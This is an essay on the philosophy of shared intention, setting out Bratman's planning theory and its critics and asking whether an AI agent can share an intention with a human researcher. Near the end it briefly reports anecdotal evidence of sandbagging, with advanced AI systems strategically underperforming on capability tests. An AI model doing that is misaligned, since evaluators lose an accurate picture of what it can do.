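# Shared intention and the second person: can an AI system intend to act with others?

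## What acting together adds to acting side by side

Shared intention is whatever it is about two or more agents that makes their action something they do together on purpose. Philosophers usually introduce it with the example of a walk. Two friends are walking down Fifth Avenue together, and a stranger happens to be walking alongside them at the same pace. Michael Bratman (2008), a Stanford philosopher who adapted the case from one of Margaret Gilbert's, observes that neither friend is walking *together with* the stranger, though someone filming the three from across the street might record no difference.

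Strangers on a crowded pavement coordinate all the time by slowing down, stepping aside, and counting on others to do the same, so coordination alone doesn't distinguish the friends from the stranger. Bratman (2022) points out in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that two people can each act on expectations about the other, knowing that the other is doing likewise, and still be merely walking alongside each other. Joint action (something agents do together, as opposed to side by side) therefore takes more than matching movements and mutual prediction.

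The difference between walking together and walking side by side is clearest when something goes wrong. If one friend stops to tie a shoelace, the other waits, but neither would wait for a stranger who happened to be walking beside them. Both friends treat the walk itself as something that can succeed or fail, and this shapes what each would do if problems arose, even when none do.

### Why look to intentions

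The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses a case from John Searle in which people scattered about a park each run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. In a second version, the same people make exactly the same movements, but as members of a dance company performing a piece set in that park. Since the movements are identical, Searle looks for the difference inside the participants. Each person running from the rain intends to get to the shelter. Each dancer intends that too, but only because of a further intention about all of them, something like "we are performing the part where everyone runs".

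Most philosophers who write on the subject agree with Searle at least that joint action depends on intentions in the individual participants. The alternative is that the dancers form a group with a mind of its own, and that the group does the intending. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can belong to such a group without caring what it does. A physics student in the 1960s might have lived on money the United States was spending to win the space race, and used it to do useful rocket research, while thinking only about a career and a mortgage. If the country intended to win, the student did not share that intention. A partner in a joint action does seem to be committed to what the partners are doing, which suggests looking for an intention in each of them.

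Some philosophers in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe think of intention as a feature of the action, not a mental state behind it, and they would resist the search for an "internal" difference. Others object that people seem to bring about some things jointly without anyone intending them, such as severe environmental damage that results from many separate projects. It's not obvious that the polluters are acting together in any interesting sense, and in any case the example doesn't affect the cases of the friends and the dancers, who act together on purpose. Costa's objection in *On Gregariousness* seems more serious. It is that the literature moves straight from individual to joint action and classes everything else as "mere aggregation", when there are social situations in between.

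### The requirement

Saying that the difference lies in the intentions doesn't yet say which intentions, or how they have to be related. One fairly demanding answer is that two partners share an intention to do something only if:

1. each of them holds an intention about their doing it;
2. these intentions mesh;
3. each, in so intending, refers to the other as "you".

The student in the space race already gives a reason for the first part. Another of Searle's cases gives a reason for the second. A driver's car has stalled, and a passer-by thinks the driver is pushing it and starts to push too, with the thought "we are pushing the car". The driver is only stretching his calves before a run. Searle says that the passer-by has the full collective intention by himself, and would have it even if he were hallucinating and nobody else were there. Even if Searle is right, the two people don't share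 an intention. Their intentions would also have to fit together. It doesn't help much for both people to have a "we" thought if one intends that they go to the beach this afternoon and the other that they spend it working in the library.

"Mesh" is the usual word for this fit, and it applies mainly to subplans. A subplan is one agent's more detailed plan for how the joint action will go. Subplans mesh when the partners can carry all of them out together, even if the subplans differ.

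The third part, which is the least familiar and the most contested, requires each partner to have the other in mind as the one addressed. An intention that *we* do something has to settle who "we" are, and on Bratman's account it does so by specifying whom the agent counts as included. A name, or a description such as "whoever is in the next office", could specify this without meeting the requirement.

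No single theory supplies all three parts. The first two appear in Bratman's work, as part of a longer list of conditions that he offers as sufficient for acting together. He leaves open whether people could act together without meeting those conditions, so treating them as necessary requires a separate argument.

### What an intention is

In Bratman's planning theory, an intention is a commitment to a course of action that settles what one will do and guides further planning. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which people say they intend many things they only hope for. Bratman developed the theory for single agents before applying it to pairs.

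Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for deciding in advance what to do instead of waiting. Deliberation takes time and effort, so there is a limit to how much of it anyone can do at the moment of action. People also need to coordinate with others and to coordinate their own activities over time.

In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This leaves open how he will get from the hotel to the airport, and because he has settled on the flight, he now has to work that out. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before comparing prices. He then chooses between a cab and a bus in the ordinary way, weighing speed and convenience against cost.

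Two demands apply in this small case. Means-end coherence requires the planner to fill in a partial plan, as nearly all plans are, with means by the time they are needed. What Bratman calls strong consistency requires that all of the planner's plans could succeed together in a world where the planner's beliefs are true.

Desires, unlike intentions, need not be jointly achievable. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, gives the example of wanting to play basketball today and also wanting to finish a paper today, while knowing that there isn't time for both. It would be irrational to intend both, but not to want both. The philosopher Facundo Alonso writes that "desire settles nothing". Someone who only desires an end can keep asking whether to pursue it, even when nothing has changed, and need not work out how to achieve it.

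Settling on a plan would be of little use if every new thought reopened the question, so intentions also resist reconsideration. Bratman treats this resistance as part of what an intention is. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre rather than a piano concert, and at the door finds that the tickets cost more than she expected, though she can still afford them. She might well choose the concert if she thought it all through again. It can still be reasonable to walk in, because rethinking takes time and effort and can disrupt other plans she has built around this one. But if she comes to believe that she can't get in, she has to reconsider, because she can't rationally go on intending to see the play.

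Here the planning theory differs from the view of Donald Davidson, who compared an intention about the future to an interim report on what seems desirable given one's present beliefs. He held that if those beliefs turn out to be wrong, there is in general no reason to act as one had intended. Bratman grants that intentions are revocable but objects that the comparison hides the pressure to keep them stable. This seems right at least for creatures who are short of time and have other people depending on them. He also thinks that whether people reconsider is mostly a matter of habit rather than decision, and the question is whether those habits serve them well over the long run.

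Another of Bratman's cases, from *Two Faces of Intention*, distinguishes intending from aiming. A man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, steering a missile at a target in each. There is a reward for hitting either target. Both games are hard, and he knows that they are linked so that he can't hit both targets. Trying for both is sensible, since it improves his chances of hitting one. But if he *intended* to hit each of them, his intentions would conflict with his beliefs and he would be irrational, which he isn't. So he doesn't have both intentions, and since the two targets are on a par, he seems to have neither. He still steers at each as skilfully as he can, and if he hits one, he hits it intentionally.

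Goal-directed behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of an intention than it looks. It would be stronger evidence if the agent also treated the matter as settled, looked for means and dropped conflicting options. Bratman says that not all goal-directed agents are planning agents. He adds that there may well be creatures who plan for themselves and are good at predicting others but can't share an intention with anyone.

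### "I", "you" and "that person"

The third part of the requirement depends on there being different ways to think of the same person. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each trip round the counter, until Perry realised that he was the shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to think "*I* am making a mess". Replacing "I" with another description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in the store", wouldn't explain why he stopped unless he also believed that *he* was that philosopher.

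Naomi Eilan (2014), in *The You Turn*, adds a second shopper to the story. Someone sees Sally trailing sugar and has the third-person thought "that person is trailing sugar". He then goes up to her and says "you are trailing sugar", and if Sally takes it in, she thinks "I am trailing sugar". All three are about the same woman and the same sugar. Only Sally can refer to Sally as "I", and only someone addressing her can refer to her as "you", but anyone who can see or describe her can think of her as "that person".

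Second-person reference is thinking or speaking of someone as the one addressed. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a distinct second-person way of thinking as well as of speaking. Richard Heck, whom Eilan quotes, holds that the second person is only a matter of language. Jane Heal holds that partners who openly cooperate think of each other in a second-person way, whether or not either of them speaks.

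### A report due on Friday

Walks and dances are short and involve little planning, so a longer example is useful. On Monday, a researcher and a partner agree to finish a ten-page grant report by Friday. The researcher will write the results, and the partner will write the budget.

In version A the partner is a colleague. If both mean it, the researcher now treats Friday as fixed, turns down a day out on Thursday, and starts to wonder when she can get the last figures. The colleague asks the finance office for the accounts. Suppose she plans seven pages of results and he plans five pages of budget. Each subplan is fine alone, but together they come to twelve pages, so they don't mesh until somebody gives way.

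In the side-by-side version, two departments each file a document with the funder, as they do every spring, and the funder's software joins the two files into one. The funder might receive the same ten pages on the same Friday, even though neither author had thought about the other.

In version B the partner is an AI agent built on a language model, which is a neural network that its developers have trained to continue text and have usually trained further to act as an assistant. The model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time: the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that someone has supplied. If Monday's agreement is no longer in the window on Thursday, it doesn't affect what the model writes that day.

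An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, instructions and often a written memory, so it can carry out multi-step tasks. For example, the model writes a request to open a spreadsheet, ordinary software opens the file and adds its contents to the context window, and the model continues from there. The memory can be as simple as a file of notes that the agent writes and later reads.

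An instance is a single conversation or task that a model is running. Many instances of the same model run at once, for different people and sometimes for the same person. An instance has no access to another's conversation unless software passes it the text.

In version B, the researcher types on Monday that she will do the results if the agent does the budget, and the agent replies that it will. It saves a note about the budget and the deadline. On Wednesday a new instance reads the note and starts on the budget. To the researcher, this can look much like version A.

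Researchers have begun to study such cases in the philosophers' terms. *When Plans Collide*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, puts pairs of language-model agents through a negotiation game with stages of joint planning drawn from Bratman. The philosophy journal Synthese issued a call for papers, *Artificial Joint Intentionality*, with a deadline of July 2026. It invited work on whether AI systems can be partners in joint activity, and on whether it matters that the human thinks of the system as a partner and not as a tool. Thinking of it as a partner may well change how she works. But the stalled-car example suggests that this can't be enough to make the intention shared, since the passer-by sincerely thought in terms of "we" while the man beside him was only stretching his calves.

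## Bratman's account: intentions that interlock and mesh

In 2009, Bratman said that the friends on Fifth Avenue share an intention to walk together, while neither shares one with the stranger. He added that this doesn't get us very far, because we don't yet know what a shared intention is. (The Warwick philosopher Stephen Butterfill quotes the remark in his course notes, *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*.) Bratman then asks what functions a shared intention serves, and looks for a set of ordinary intentions, some held by each partner, that would serve the same functions.

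### The jobs a shared intention does

For Bratman, a shared intention coordinates the partners' planning and actions, and structures their bargaining. Butterfill's example is two people who share an intention to cook dinner. When planning, each chooses ingredients and tools that go with what the other is bringing. When cooking, they prepare the ingredients in the right order. If one wants soup and the other wants a roast, they bargain on the assumption that they will cook together.

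Strangers can bargain too, but usually about whether to do anything together. When the researcher and her colleague argue over pages, they assume that there will be one report and that both of them are writing it.

Bratman also requires a shared intention to connect with the partners' private intentions in the normal way. If the colleague plans to spend Thursday at his sister's, he has to fit the visit and the budget into the same week, just as he would with two private plans. Butterfill's slides, also titled *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, present this as a difficulty for Searle, who treats the "we" intention as an attitude of its own kind. Searle would have to explain how such an attitude can conflict with ordinary intentions or contribute to them. Butterfill thinks such an explanation is possible, but that Searle hasn't attempted it. Bratman has less to explain because he builds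 shared intention from ordinary intentions.

Bratman's larger ambition is to show that small-scale acting together requires no fundamentally new concepts, metaphysics or norms once there are individual planners who know enough about each other's minds, a claim Butterfill quotes in *Joint Action*.

### The conditions

A and B are the partners, and J is the activity. $I_A(J)$ means "A intends that A and B J", and $P_A$ is A's subplan for J. The following list is based on Bratman's texts from 1993 to 2022.

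1. $I_A(J)$ and $I_B(J)$. Each partner intends that they J.
2. $I_A(J \text{ by way of } I_A(J),\ I_B(J) \text{ and meshing } P_A, P_B)$, and the same for B. Each intends that they J because of both partners' intentions, and through subplans that mesh.
3. $I_A(J \text{ by way of } R)$, and the same for B, where $R$ is mutual responsiveness. Each intends that they J by adjusting to the other's plans and actions in ways that keep J on course.
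4. $I_A(J)$ persists if and only if $I_B(J)$ persists, other things equal.
5. $CK(1\text{–}4)$. The first four conditions are common knowledge: each partner knows that they hold, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

The 1993 version had only the first, second and fifth. Bratman added the fourth in 1997. Responsiveness goes back to his 1992 paper on "shared cooperative activity". Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, summarises the other marks of such activity as commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. By his 2014 book *Shared Agency*, Bratman had made responsiveness part of what each partner intends, and he derived the demand for mesh from it.

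The first condition speaks of intending *that we J*, which is slightly unusual English. People mostly intend *to* do things, and the things are their own actions. Searle objected that no football player can have "we are executing a pass play" as the whole content of his intention, because no one can execute a pass play by himself. Bratman simply denies that people can intend only their own actions. (Gilbert, on the other side, denies that participants need any such personal intention at all.)

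The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* points out that shared intention requires more than each partner intending his or her own part. If my part in our walk is to keep up a certain pace, I can intend to do my part and also intend to trip you. If "my part" means my part in a *joint* walk, with everything that implies, then a definition of shared intention in these terms uses the notion it was supposed to explain.

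Bratman says that intentions "interlock" when each partner intends that J come about partly through the other's intention. The third condition, responsiveness, is easiest to see in music, as when the cellist and viola player in a quartet adjust to each other to keep the piece going. Responsiveness also explains why partners help each other. If two people share an intention to travel to Boston and one can't manage his luggage alone, the other has a reason to carry some of it, because the trip she intends includes his getting there.

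The fourth condition can hold for different reasons. Bratman mentions that the trip may be no fun alone, that each may need the other's help to board the plane, and that the two may have exchanged promises.

This is a lot to have in mind during an ordinary trip, but Bratman replies that the complicated contents can be tacit. A traveller may consciously think only "we're going to Boston" and still be disposed to keep track of what her companion is trying to do, and to react with something like "oh darn it!" when she notices that she has let him down. A separate objection is that even tacit contents may be too complicated for young children.

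### Car trunks and house paint

The first condition is not sufficient by itself. In *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a comment on Bratman's 2014 book, Ludwig imagines four people whose apartments open onto one courtyard. Each has picked the national anthem for an audition. Each knows that the other three have picked it too and practise at six with the windows open, but doesn't know that the others know the same thing. So each intends that the four of them sing the anthem together, by joining in at six. At six they sing it together, but not *intentionally together*, because nobody's plan includes the others as knowing participants.

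In Bratman's own example, two people each intend that they go to New York together, and each plans to bring this about by throwing the other into the trunk of a car. In his lecture slides, where the destination is San Francisco, he calls this the "mafia sense" of going together. Both people satisfy the first condition but fail the second, because neither intends the trip to come about through the other's intention.

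Butterfill doubts that the case shows that partners must also have intentions about each other's intentions. In *Objections to the Simple Theory of Joint Action*, he compares Bratman's account with a simpler theory, on which people act together intentionally when each intends that they do it and their intentions are appropriately related to their actions. If the kidnapper carries out his plan, the person in the trunk isn't travelling because of his own intention to travel, so this already isn't joint action on the simple theory. If the kidnapper doesn't carry it out, Butterfill finds it at best unclear that having had the plan matters.

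This seems right about joint action but is less convincing about shared intention, which partners can have days before they act. The day before the trip, both kidnappers intend that they go to New York, and nothing has yet gone wrong in how their intentions lead to their movements, but it would be odd to say that they share an intention to go. Bratman's second condition addresses this case, which the simple theory leaves out.

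Butterfill thinks that other examples support the condition. In one, two gangsters pull guns on each other at the same moment, and each says "let's walk". Each then walks because he intends that they walk, so according to the simple theory, this is joint action. Butterfill thought this conclusion was absurd until two philosophers independently told him that it was joint action and that coercion doesn't rule this out. He grants that he risks merely organising his intuitions here.

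His other example is harder to dismiss. Two sisters leaving an aeroplane tacitly agree to take revenge on the drunken hen party behind them by blocking the aisle. On another flight, two strangers happen to be standing so that between them they block the aisle. Each correctly expects the other to stay put, and each intends that the two of them block it. Only the sisters act together. The second condition correctly excludes the strangers, because it makes no difference to either of them that the other *intends* anything, and a large suitcase in the same place would have blocked the aisle just as well.

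The example of the house in two colours motivates the other half of the second condition, about subplans. Two people each intend that they paint the house together, and that they do it partly because of the other's intention. But one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple all over. In the early versions of the example, one painter means to get his colour by tricking the other. These two don't seem to share an intention to paint the house, even though neither kidnaps the other and each is counting on the other's willing help.

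Bratman requires the partners to *intend* that their subplans mesh, because a lucky match isn't enough. If both painters happened to buy green, but neither was disposed to adjust had the other bought purple, their attitude would still not be cooperative.

### Twelve pages into ten

The researcher's seven pages of results and her colleague's five pages of budget were two pages too many. With $r$ pages of results and $b$ pages of budget, their subplans mesh, as far as length goes, just in case

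$$r + b \le 10.$$

Monday's subplans fail this test, but the two may still share an intention on Monday. The second condition concerns what each of them intends. Even before their subplans mesh, each can intend that they finish the report by way of subplans that do. In the 2014 book Bratman says that partners in this position have a problem, and that they will normally try to solve it by adjusting one or both subplans, perhaps by bargaining. So the requirement that partners' intentions "mesh" is more plausibly read as requiring each partner to intend to make the subplans fit. If the subplans already had to fit, the requirement would rule out nearly every joint project in its first week.

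Suppose she moves a page of tables into an online supplement and he merges two notes on travel costs. Now $r = 6$ and $b = 4$, so the total is 10 and the subplans mesh. They would also mesh at 7 and 3, or at 5 and 5. Mesh doesn't determine which division is fair or good, so the partners have to settle that between themselves.

She has reason to give up a page because she intends that they finish by way of *his* plan as well as hers. That intention, his plan for five pages and her plan for seven can't all succeed within the limit, so the consistency she owes to her own plans pushes her towards fitting in with his. If he were just someone else who used the same file, his five pages would be an obstacle, and the sensible thing might be to fill her seven first. Bratman thus derives a demand between two people from norms that apply to each of them individually. The philosopher Abraham Roth agrees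 that partners' plans constrain one another in this way, but resists the idea that an extra intention in each partner explains it.

Now suppose that she won't go below seven pages. She could bargain by arguing that reviewers care more about results, and he might agree to cut the budget to three pages, for a total of ten.

She could also force him to keep to three pages. She controls the shared file, so she could lock the budget section at that length. The report would again come to $7 + 3 = 10$ pages. But her plan can succeed only if his plan for five pages fails, so their subplans don't mesh, and she isn't trying to make them mesh.

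Or she could trick him by saying that the funder allows only three pages for budgets. He believes her and plans three. This case is harder for the account because their subplans can now both succeed, so they mesh by the letter of the definition. But the fifth condition fails, because her plan works only as long as he doesn't know about it. The third condition looks doubtful too, since she is steering his planning rather than responding to it.

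The finished report is the same in all three cases, so someone who saw only its ten pages couldn't tell whether the partners had bargained. This matters for experiments that apply Bratman's stages to language models.

Forcing or tricking a partner may not always destroy the shared intention. Bratman discusses shared intentions in which one person has coerced or deceived the other into taking part, and asks whether these create obligations, so he evidently thinks such cases are possible. His second condition rules out overriding the partner about *how* to do the thing. Following Bratman's 1993 paper, Blomberg places a similar restriction on shared *cooperative* intentions, which he treats as one kind of shared intention. The partners can't rationally and intentionally use physical force to make each other carry out the intention in a certain way. *Cooperation* goes further and argues that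 people can share an intention and still fail to act cooperatively in carrying it out. On that view, the house painters' conflict over colour may show only that they are bad partners.

Bratman's 2014 book requires partners to intend that their subplans mesh "all the way down", which Ludwig thinks is too strong. Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, starting on opposite sides and working clockwise. They miscommunicate slightly, so Jake starts further round than Sue expects. Each stops on reaching the place where the other began, and the house is painted. Their subplans never quite meshed, but it would be pedantic to deny that they painted the house together intentionally.

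Ludwig has trouble saying how far partners' subplans can fail to mesh. A man who sometimes secretly spoils his brother's work, so as not to be outshone, may still be building a boat with him. But requiring only that *some* subplans mesh would let in a more elaborate Mafia case. Two members of rival crime families in Miami have orders to kidnap each other and take each other to New York. Each has infiltrated the other's organisation, and it's common knowledge between them that each plans to invite the other to a deserted lot and overpower him there. Their subplans mesh until they get to the lot. Ludwig suggests that partners need to intend to share an understanding of their roles, at least when they act and within some margin of error. He admits that he doesn't know exactly where the limit is.

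Bratman doesn't require the partners' reasons to mesh. The researcher may want the grant for the science while her colleague wants it because it pays his salary, and they can still share the intention. Legislators from rival parties pass laws together, each side for reasons the other finds unacceptable. Some philosophers, including Tuomela, require shared reasons for the fullest kind of acting together, but Bratman regards it as a virtue of his account that it doesn't require them.

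### What a sufficient condition can't do

In 1992 Bratman offered his conditions as both necessary and sufficient. By 1997 he claimed only that they were sufficient, conceding that shared intention "might be multiply realizable", meaning that quite different arrangements might also constitute it. In 2022 he called this a "strategy of sufficiency" and explicitly allowed for other psychological mechanisms.

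This is enough for his own purpose. If one arrangement of ordinary intentions suffices for acting together, then acting together doesn't *have* to involve a group mind or a primitive "we" attitude. It isn't enough for someone who wants to use the conditions to keep AI systems out. Write $C$ for the conditions and $S$ for shared intention. Bratman claims that

$$C \Rightarrow S,$$

and from this together with "not $C$" nothing follows about $S$. Being a sparrow is enough for being a bird, and penguins aren't sparrows. An argument that an AI agent fails one of the conditions, and *therefore* can't share an intention with the researcher, needs the converse premise, $S \Rightarrow C$. Bratman no longer asserts it, so the person making the argument has to defend it.

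Ludwig's comments make such a defence look harder. He complains that a sufficient condition can contain redundant parts. If $C$ suffices for shared intention, so does $C$ plus the requirement that everyone wear an orange hat, but it wouldn't matter if an agent failed only the hat requirement. Until we know which of Bratman's conditions are redundant, we don't know whether failing a given one matters.

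A critic would do better to start from the jobs that a shared intention does. If nothing about a researcher and an AI agent coordinates their actions and their planning, or gives them a common framework for bargaining, it's hard to see what it could mean to say that they share an intention. Bratman encourages this reading when he says that in setting out the conditions he is setting out what the work *is*. But this reading makes the question an empirical one about what goes on between the two, and a missing condition no longer settles it.

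Anything that met all five conditions would count as a partner, whatever it was made of. The first thing to check would be whether it has intentions in the planning theory's sense, as the conditions require. Bratman also limits his account to what he calls modest sociality, small-scale acting together in which no partner has authority over the other. An assistant that has to do what the researcher tells it may fall outside that limit, in which case the account doesn't settle whether it counts as a partner.

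Bratman's conditions may not even be sufficient for shared intention. Butterfill sketches a possible counterexample in a handout, in which one partner intends that they do $J_1$ and the other intends that they do $J_2$, where the same events could count as both. For instance, a researcher intends that they write a report that wins the grant, and her colleague intends that they write one that embarrasses the finance office. Each intends that this come about through both of their intentions and meshing subplans, and all of this is common knowledge. Butterfill calls the result an *unshared* intention. If he is right, it is unclear whether making $J_1$ and $J_2$ the same would supply what is missing. However, he also writes in his course notes that no published objection to Bratman's account has yet succeeded, despite many attempts.

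### Whether "we J" already assumes acting together

Bratman's conditions explain our shared intention to J partly in terms of my intention that *we J*. If "we J" already means that we do J together on purpose, the account assumes what it is meant to explain. The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid makes this objection, arguing that I can intend that we J only because we intend J.

Bratman replies by describing J neutrally. In "we travel together to Boston", "together" covers even two strangers on the same plane. The rest of his account turns joint travel in this thin sense into a shared activity, so the explanation isn't circular. Hoffman found the neutral description somewhat superfluous, but without it Bratman would have no answer to Schmid. Ludwig's view of group action suggests that the thin sense is easy to satisfy, since he holds that any random group of agents does *something* together.

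The reply works well for travelling, painting and producing ten pages. It's harder to apply to activities that seem to be joint by nature, such as having a conversation or getting married, because it needs a description that is neutral about whether people are doing them together on purpose. One could describe just the noises and movements, but those aren't what people intend when they intend to have a conversation. Perhaps Bratman can build such activities up in stages from simpler ones that have neutral descriptions. Otherwise he can claim only that his conditions are sufficient, and that he has explained sharing an intention for the activities that have neutral descriptions. That would still refute anyone who claimed that sharing an intention *always* requires something new.

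Schmid's charge can also be made about the word "we" rather than the activity. Even if J is neutral, thinking "we" might presuppose a group. But Bratman takes the "we" only to specify who is included, and a pair of strangers is easy to specify, so the word needn't presuppose much of a group.

### Intending what is partly up to someone else

On Bratman's own theory, to intend something is to settle it. Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, argues that this creates a problem for "I intend that we J". Suppose you and I decide to lift a sofa together. If I have settled that we will lift it, I have settled what you will do, and I can't also think of your lifting as still up to you. You are in the same position with respect to me. In Velleman's words, the model seems to require "more discretion than there is to go around".

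There's no difficulty if I'm your commanding officer, since what you do is then up to me, but we wouldn't be sharing an intention. It also doesn't help if each of us settles only whether to lift our own end and hopes the other person will lift theirs. We would then have a common goal that neither of us had settled on.

Bratman has answered this in two steps. In 1997 he argued that people can intend things that depend on more than their own decisions, as long as they can reasonably predict the rest. Someone can intend to work on his tan at the beach this afternoon if he can predict that it will be sunny. The second step uses the fourth condition, on persistence. The researcher has good reason to think that her colleague will keep intending that they finish the report if she does, and partly because she does. So whether they finish depends on whether she keeps to her intention. The same is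 true of him, without contradiction, because each settles the matter *given* how the other will respond.

Velleman accepted Bratman's answer. In a footnote to the paper that makes the objection, he writes that he is convinced Bratman has "successfully refuted it", and that he has left the objection in because Bratman quotes and discusses it. He keeps a smaller complaint, that talk of "we" intentions only restates the problem of sharing discretion in a form that Bratman can then solve.

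The *Shared Agency* entry raises some doubt about whether someone who *predicts* what a partner will do, as one predicts the weather, is really treating them as a partner. But it also notes that predicting an action doesn't make it involuntary. The researcher can be confident that her colleague will deliver because she thinks he does what he says he will, and it is still his decision. On this point, Bratman speaks of being in a position to *trust* the partner to some extent, which fits such cases better than the sunbather example does.

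Velleman's own solution has each person intend to act on condition that the other intends likewise. Critics have objected that two people with only conditional intentions could just as reasonably both do nothing. This objection applies less to Bratman's account because his fourth condition concerns when an intention persists and isn't part of what either person intends, so neither is waiting for the other to go first. The condition doesn't explain how the two intentions begin, but in the grant report example, Monday's conversation seems enough to explain that.

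### Whether it all has to be in the open

Bratman justifies the fifth condition by the jobs of shared intention. Partners plan together how to carry out their shared intention, so they have to be able to think about it *as* shared. They can hardly bargain within a framework if one of them doesn't know it exists.

This shows that common knowledge is normal and useful, but not that it is part of what sharing an intention consists in. Butterfill refers readers to Blomberg's 2016 paper, *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency*, for the case against the condition, and Ludwig also argues against it. He imagines people in a high-stakes situation who have the intentions Bratman describes but lack common knowledge of one another's intentions. They also have little confidence that they will succeed or that the others will persist. Suppose that everything nevertheless goes exactly as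 each intends, by way of everyone's intentions and subplans. Ludwig suggests that they have then acted together intentionally, in which case common knowledge wasn't needed. If they haven't, he finds it hard to see how adding common knowledge would have made the difference. The same argument applies to the condition about persistence.

A lost email is a smaller example of the same point. The researcher writes on Monday, "I'll do six pages if you'll do four." Her colleague agrees, but his reply goes into her spam folder. She thinks he has probably agreed, and they both start work. On Friday the two parts fit together. He knew what she intended, but she could only guess at his intention, so they never had common knowledge. It still seems more natural to say that they wrote the report together than that they wrote it side by side.

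Defenders of the condition can say that such pairs are fragile. If the limit had changed on Wednesday, she might not have known whether there was anyone to renegotiate with. That's true, but Ludwig would reply that this point concerns how *stable* a shared intention is. A person's private intentions are also more stable if she knows she can carry them out, but nobody includes that knowledge in the definition of intending.

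Bratman's 2022 wording is weaker than "common knowledge" suggests. It requires only that the other conditions be "to a large extent out in the open", meaning that each partner *could* come to know about them from evidence. The lost email might meet this requirement, since the colleague's reply was in her spam folder all week. The kidnapper's secret plan and the lie about the three-page limit should still fail, since neither would work if the partner found out. If Bratman's condition is mainly meant to rule out concealment, the weaker version does so while requiring less of the partners.

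### Who "we" are

Ludwig also argues that responsiveness is unnecessary, because saboteurs with orders not to contact one another can still carry out a mission together. If he is right about this and about common knowledge, the core of the account is that each partner intends that *we* J, by way of both partners' intentions and subplans that more or less mesh, and the account then depends heavily on what "we" means.

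Bratman says little about who "we" includes. In 2022 he describes the intention that we J as "doubly reflexive" because it involves my intention to act accordingly and specifies who, from my perspective, is included in "we". The partners' specifications presumably have to agree. If the researcher means herself and the colleague in the next office, and he means himself and the head of department, they don't share an intention, however well their subplans fit.

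But two specifications can include the same people and still pick them out differently. The researcher might think "he and I", with her colleague's face in mind. She might think "I and whoever finance has put on the budget", without knowing who that is. Or she might think "you and I". Bratman's 1993 text uses "you" in clauses such as "you intend that we J", but only as a label for the second partner, and the labels A and B serve the same purpose. The word isn't part of what either partner thinks.

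Any of these ways of thinking might be enough for the five conditions. Someone who knows her partner only as "whoever finance has put on the budget" can still intend that the two of them finish by way of that person's intention, and can adjust her pages when a draft comes back with no name on it. It isn't clear whether she can keep bargaining with the other, and take a proposal as made to *her*, without at some point thinking of that person as "you".

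## Whether an AI system can hold an intention

Bratman's first condition is that each partner intends that they J. In version B of the grant report, the AI agent replied on Monday that it would do the budget. If the agent had no intention behind that reply, the researcher is in much the same position as the passer-by with the stalled car. She intends that the two of them finish the report, but her partner has no intention for hers to mesh with.

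The planning theory describes intentions by their function, so we can look for one in an AI agent without first deciding whether the agent is conscious. But having an intention takes more than pursuing a goal, since the man with the two video games aimed at each target without intending to hit either.

### Speaking without aims

A promise is a speech act, an act performed by saying something, and doing something on purpose takes an intention. So if language models have no intentions, the agent's "I'll do the budget" has the form of a promise but isn't one. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* draws a stronger conclusion from the same premise, that the words have no meaning. It argues that the same words can refer to different things on different occasions, and that the speaker's intention has to determine which. "The budget" could mean this grant's budget or the department's, and without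 a speaker's intention nothing would make it mean either.

Both arguments assume that language models lack intentions, so neither gives a reason to believe it. One reason critics give is that the models have no aims of their own. Enactivists, who ground agency in how living things maintain themselves, hold a strict version of this view. Fourie (2026) sets out their three conditions in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*: an agent has to distinguish itself from its surroundings, set its own norms from what it needs to survive, and actively regulate its interactions with the environment. Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions and conclude that current language models aren't agents.

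It isn't clear why an intention would require all this. Bratman argued that we decide things in advance because deliberation takes time and people have to coordinate. Neither reason depends on the agent having to stay alive. An AI agent with a deadline, a limited context window and a human partner will also do its task worse if it reconsiders every decision at every step.

A milder version of the argument concerns who chooses the goal. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, say that humans mostly specify the goals of current AI agents, leaving the systems free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. But this is also true of many employees. The colleague in version A can intend to write the budget even if the head of department told him to. The critic can answer that the colleague took the job for reasons of his own, such as his salary, and that the AI agent has no reasons of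 its own. This difference is real, but it matters only if every intention has to rest on something the agent wants for itself. The critic would have to argue for that requirement separately, because the planning theory treats intending as a distinct state that doesn't reduce to desires and beliefs.

Critics also deny that a language model can hold intentions because it only continues text. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this the "just an X" fallacy. A system that continues text may do other things too, just as a basketball player is not only a basketball player. A critic could respond that text prediction fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody knows how to show this, and that a critic who doesn't count understanding and answering among the things the system does has assumed the conclusion.

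Some critics ask whether the system could get something wrong on purpose rather than by malfunctioning. A colleague who dislikes the project can write a bad budget deliberately. If the AI agent could write a bad one only by malfunctioning, it seems odd to say that it ever writes a good one deliberately. This test is useful, but AI systems no longer obviously fail it. Fourie mentions anecdotal evidence of "sandbagging", in which advanced systems strategically underperform on tests of their abilities. Critics can still say that training made the systems do this, but upbringing also explains much of what people do, and we don't usually conclude that they didn't intend it.

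### Intentions about other minds

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models can't form intentions about mental states because they lack a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions and to use them to explain what people do. He takes no stand on whether language models can form intentions at all.

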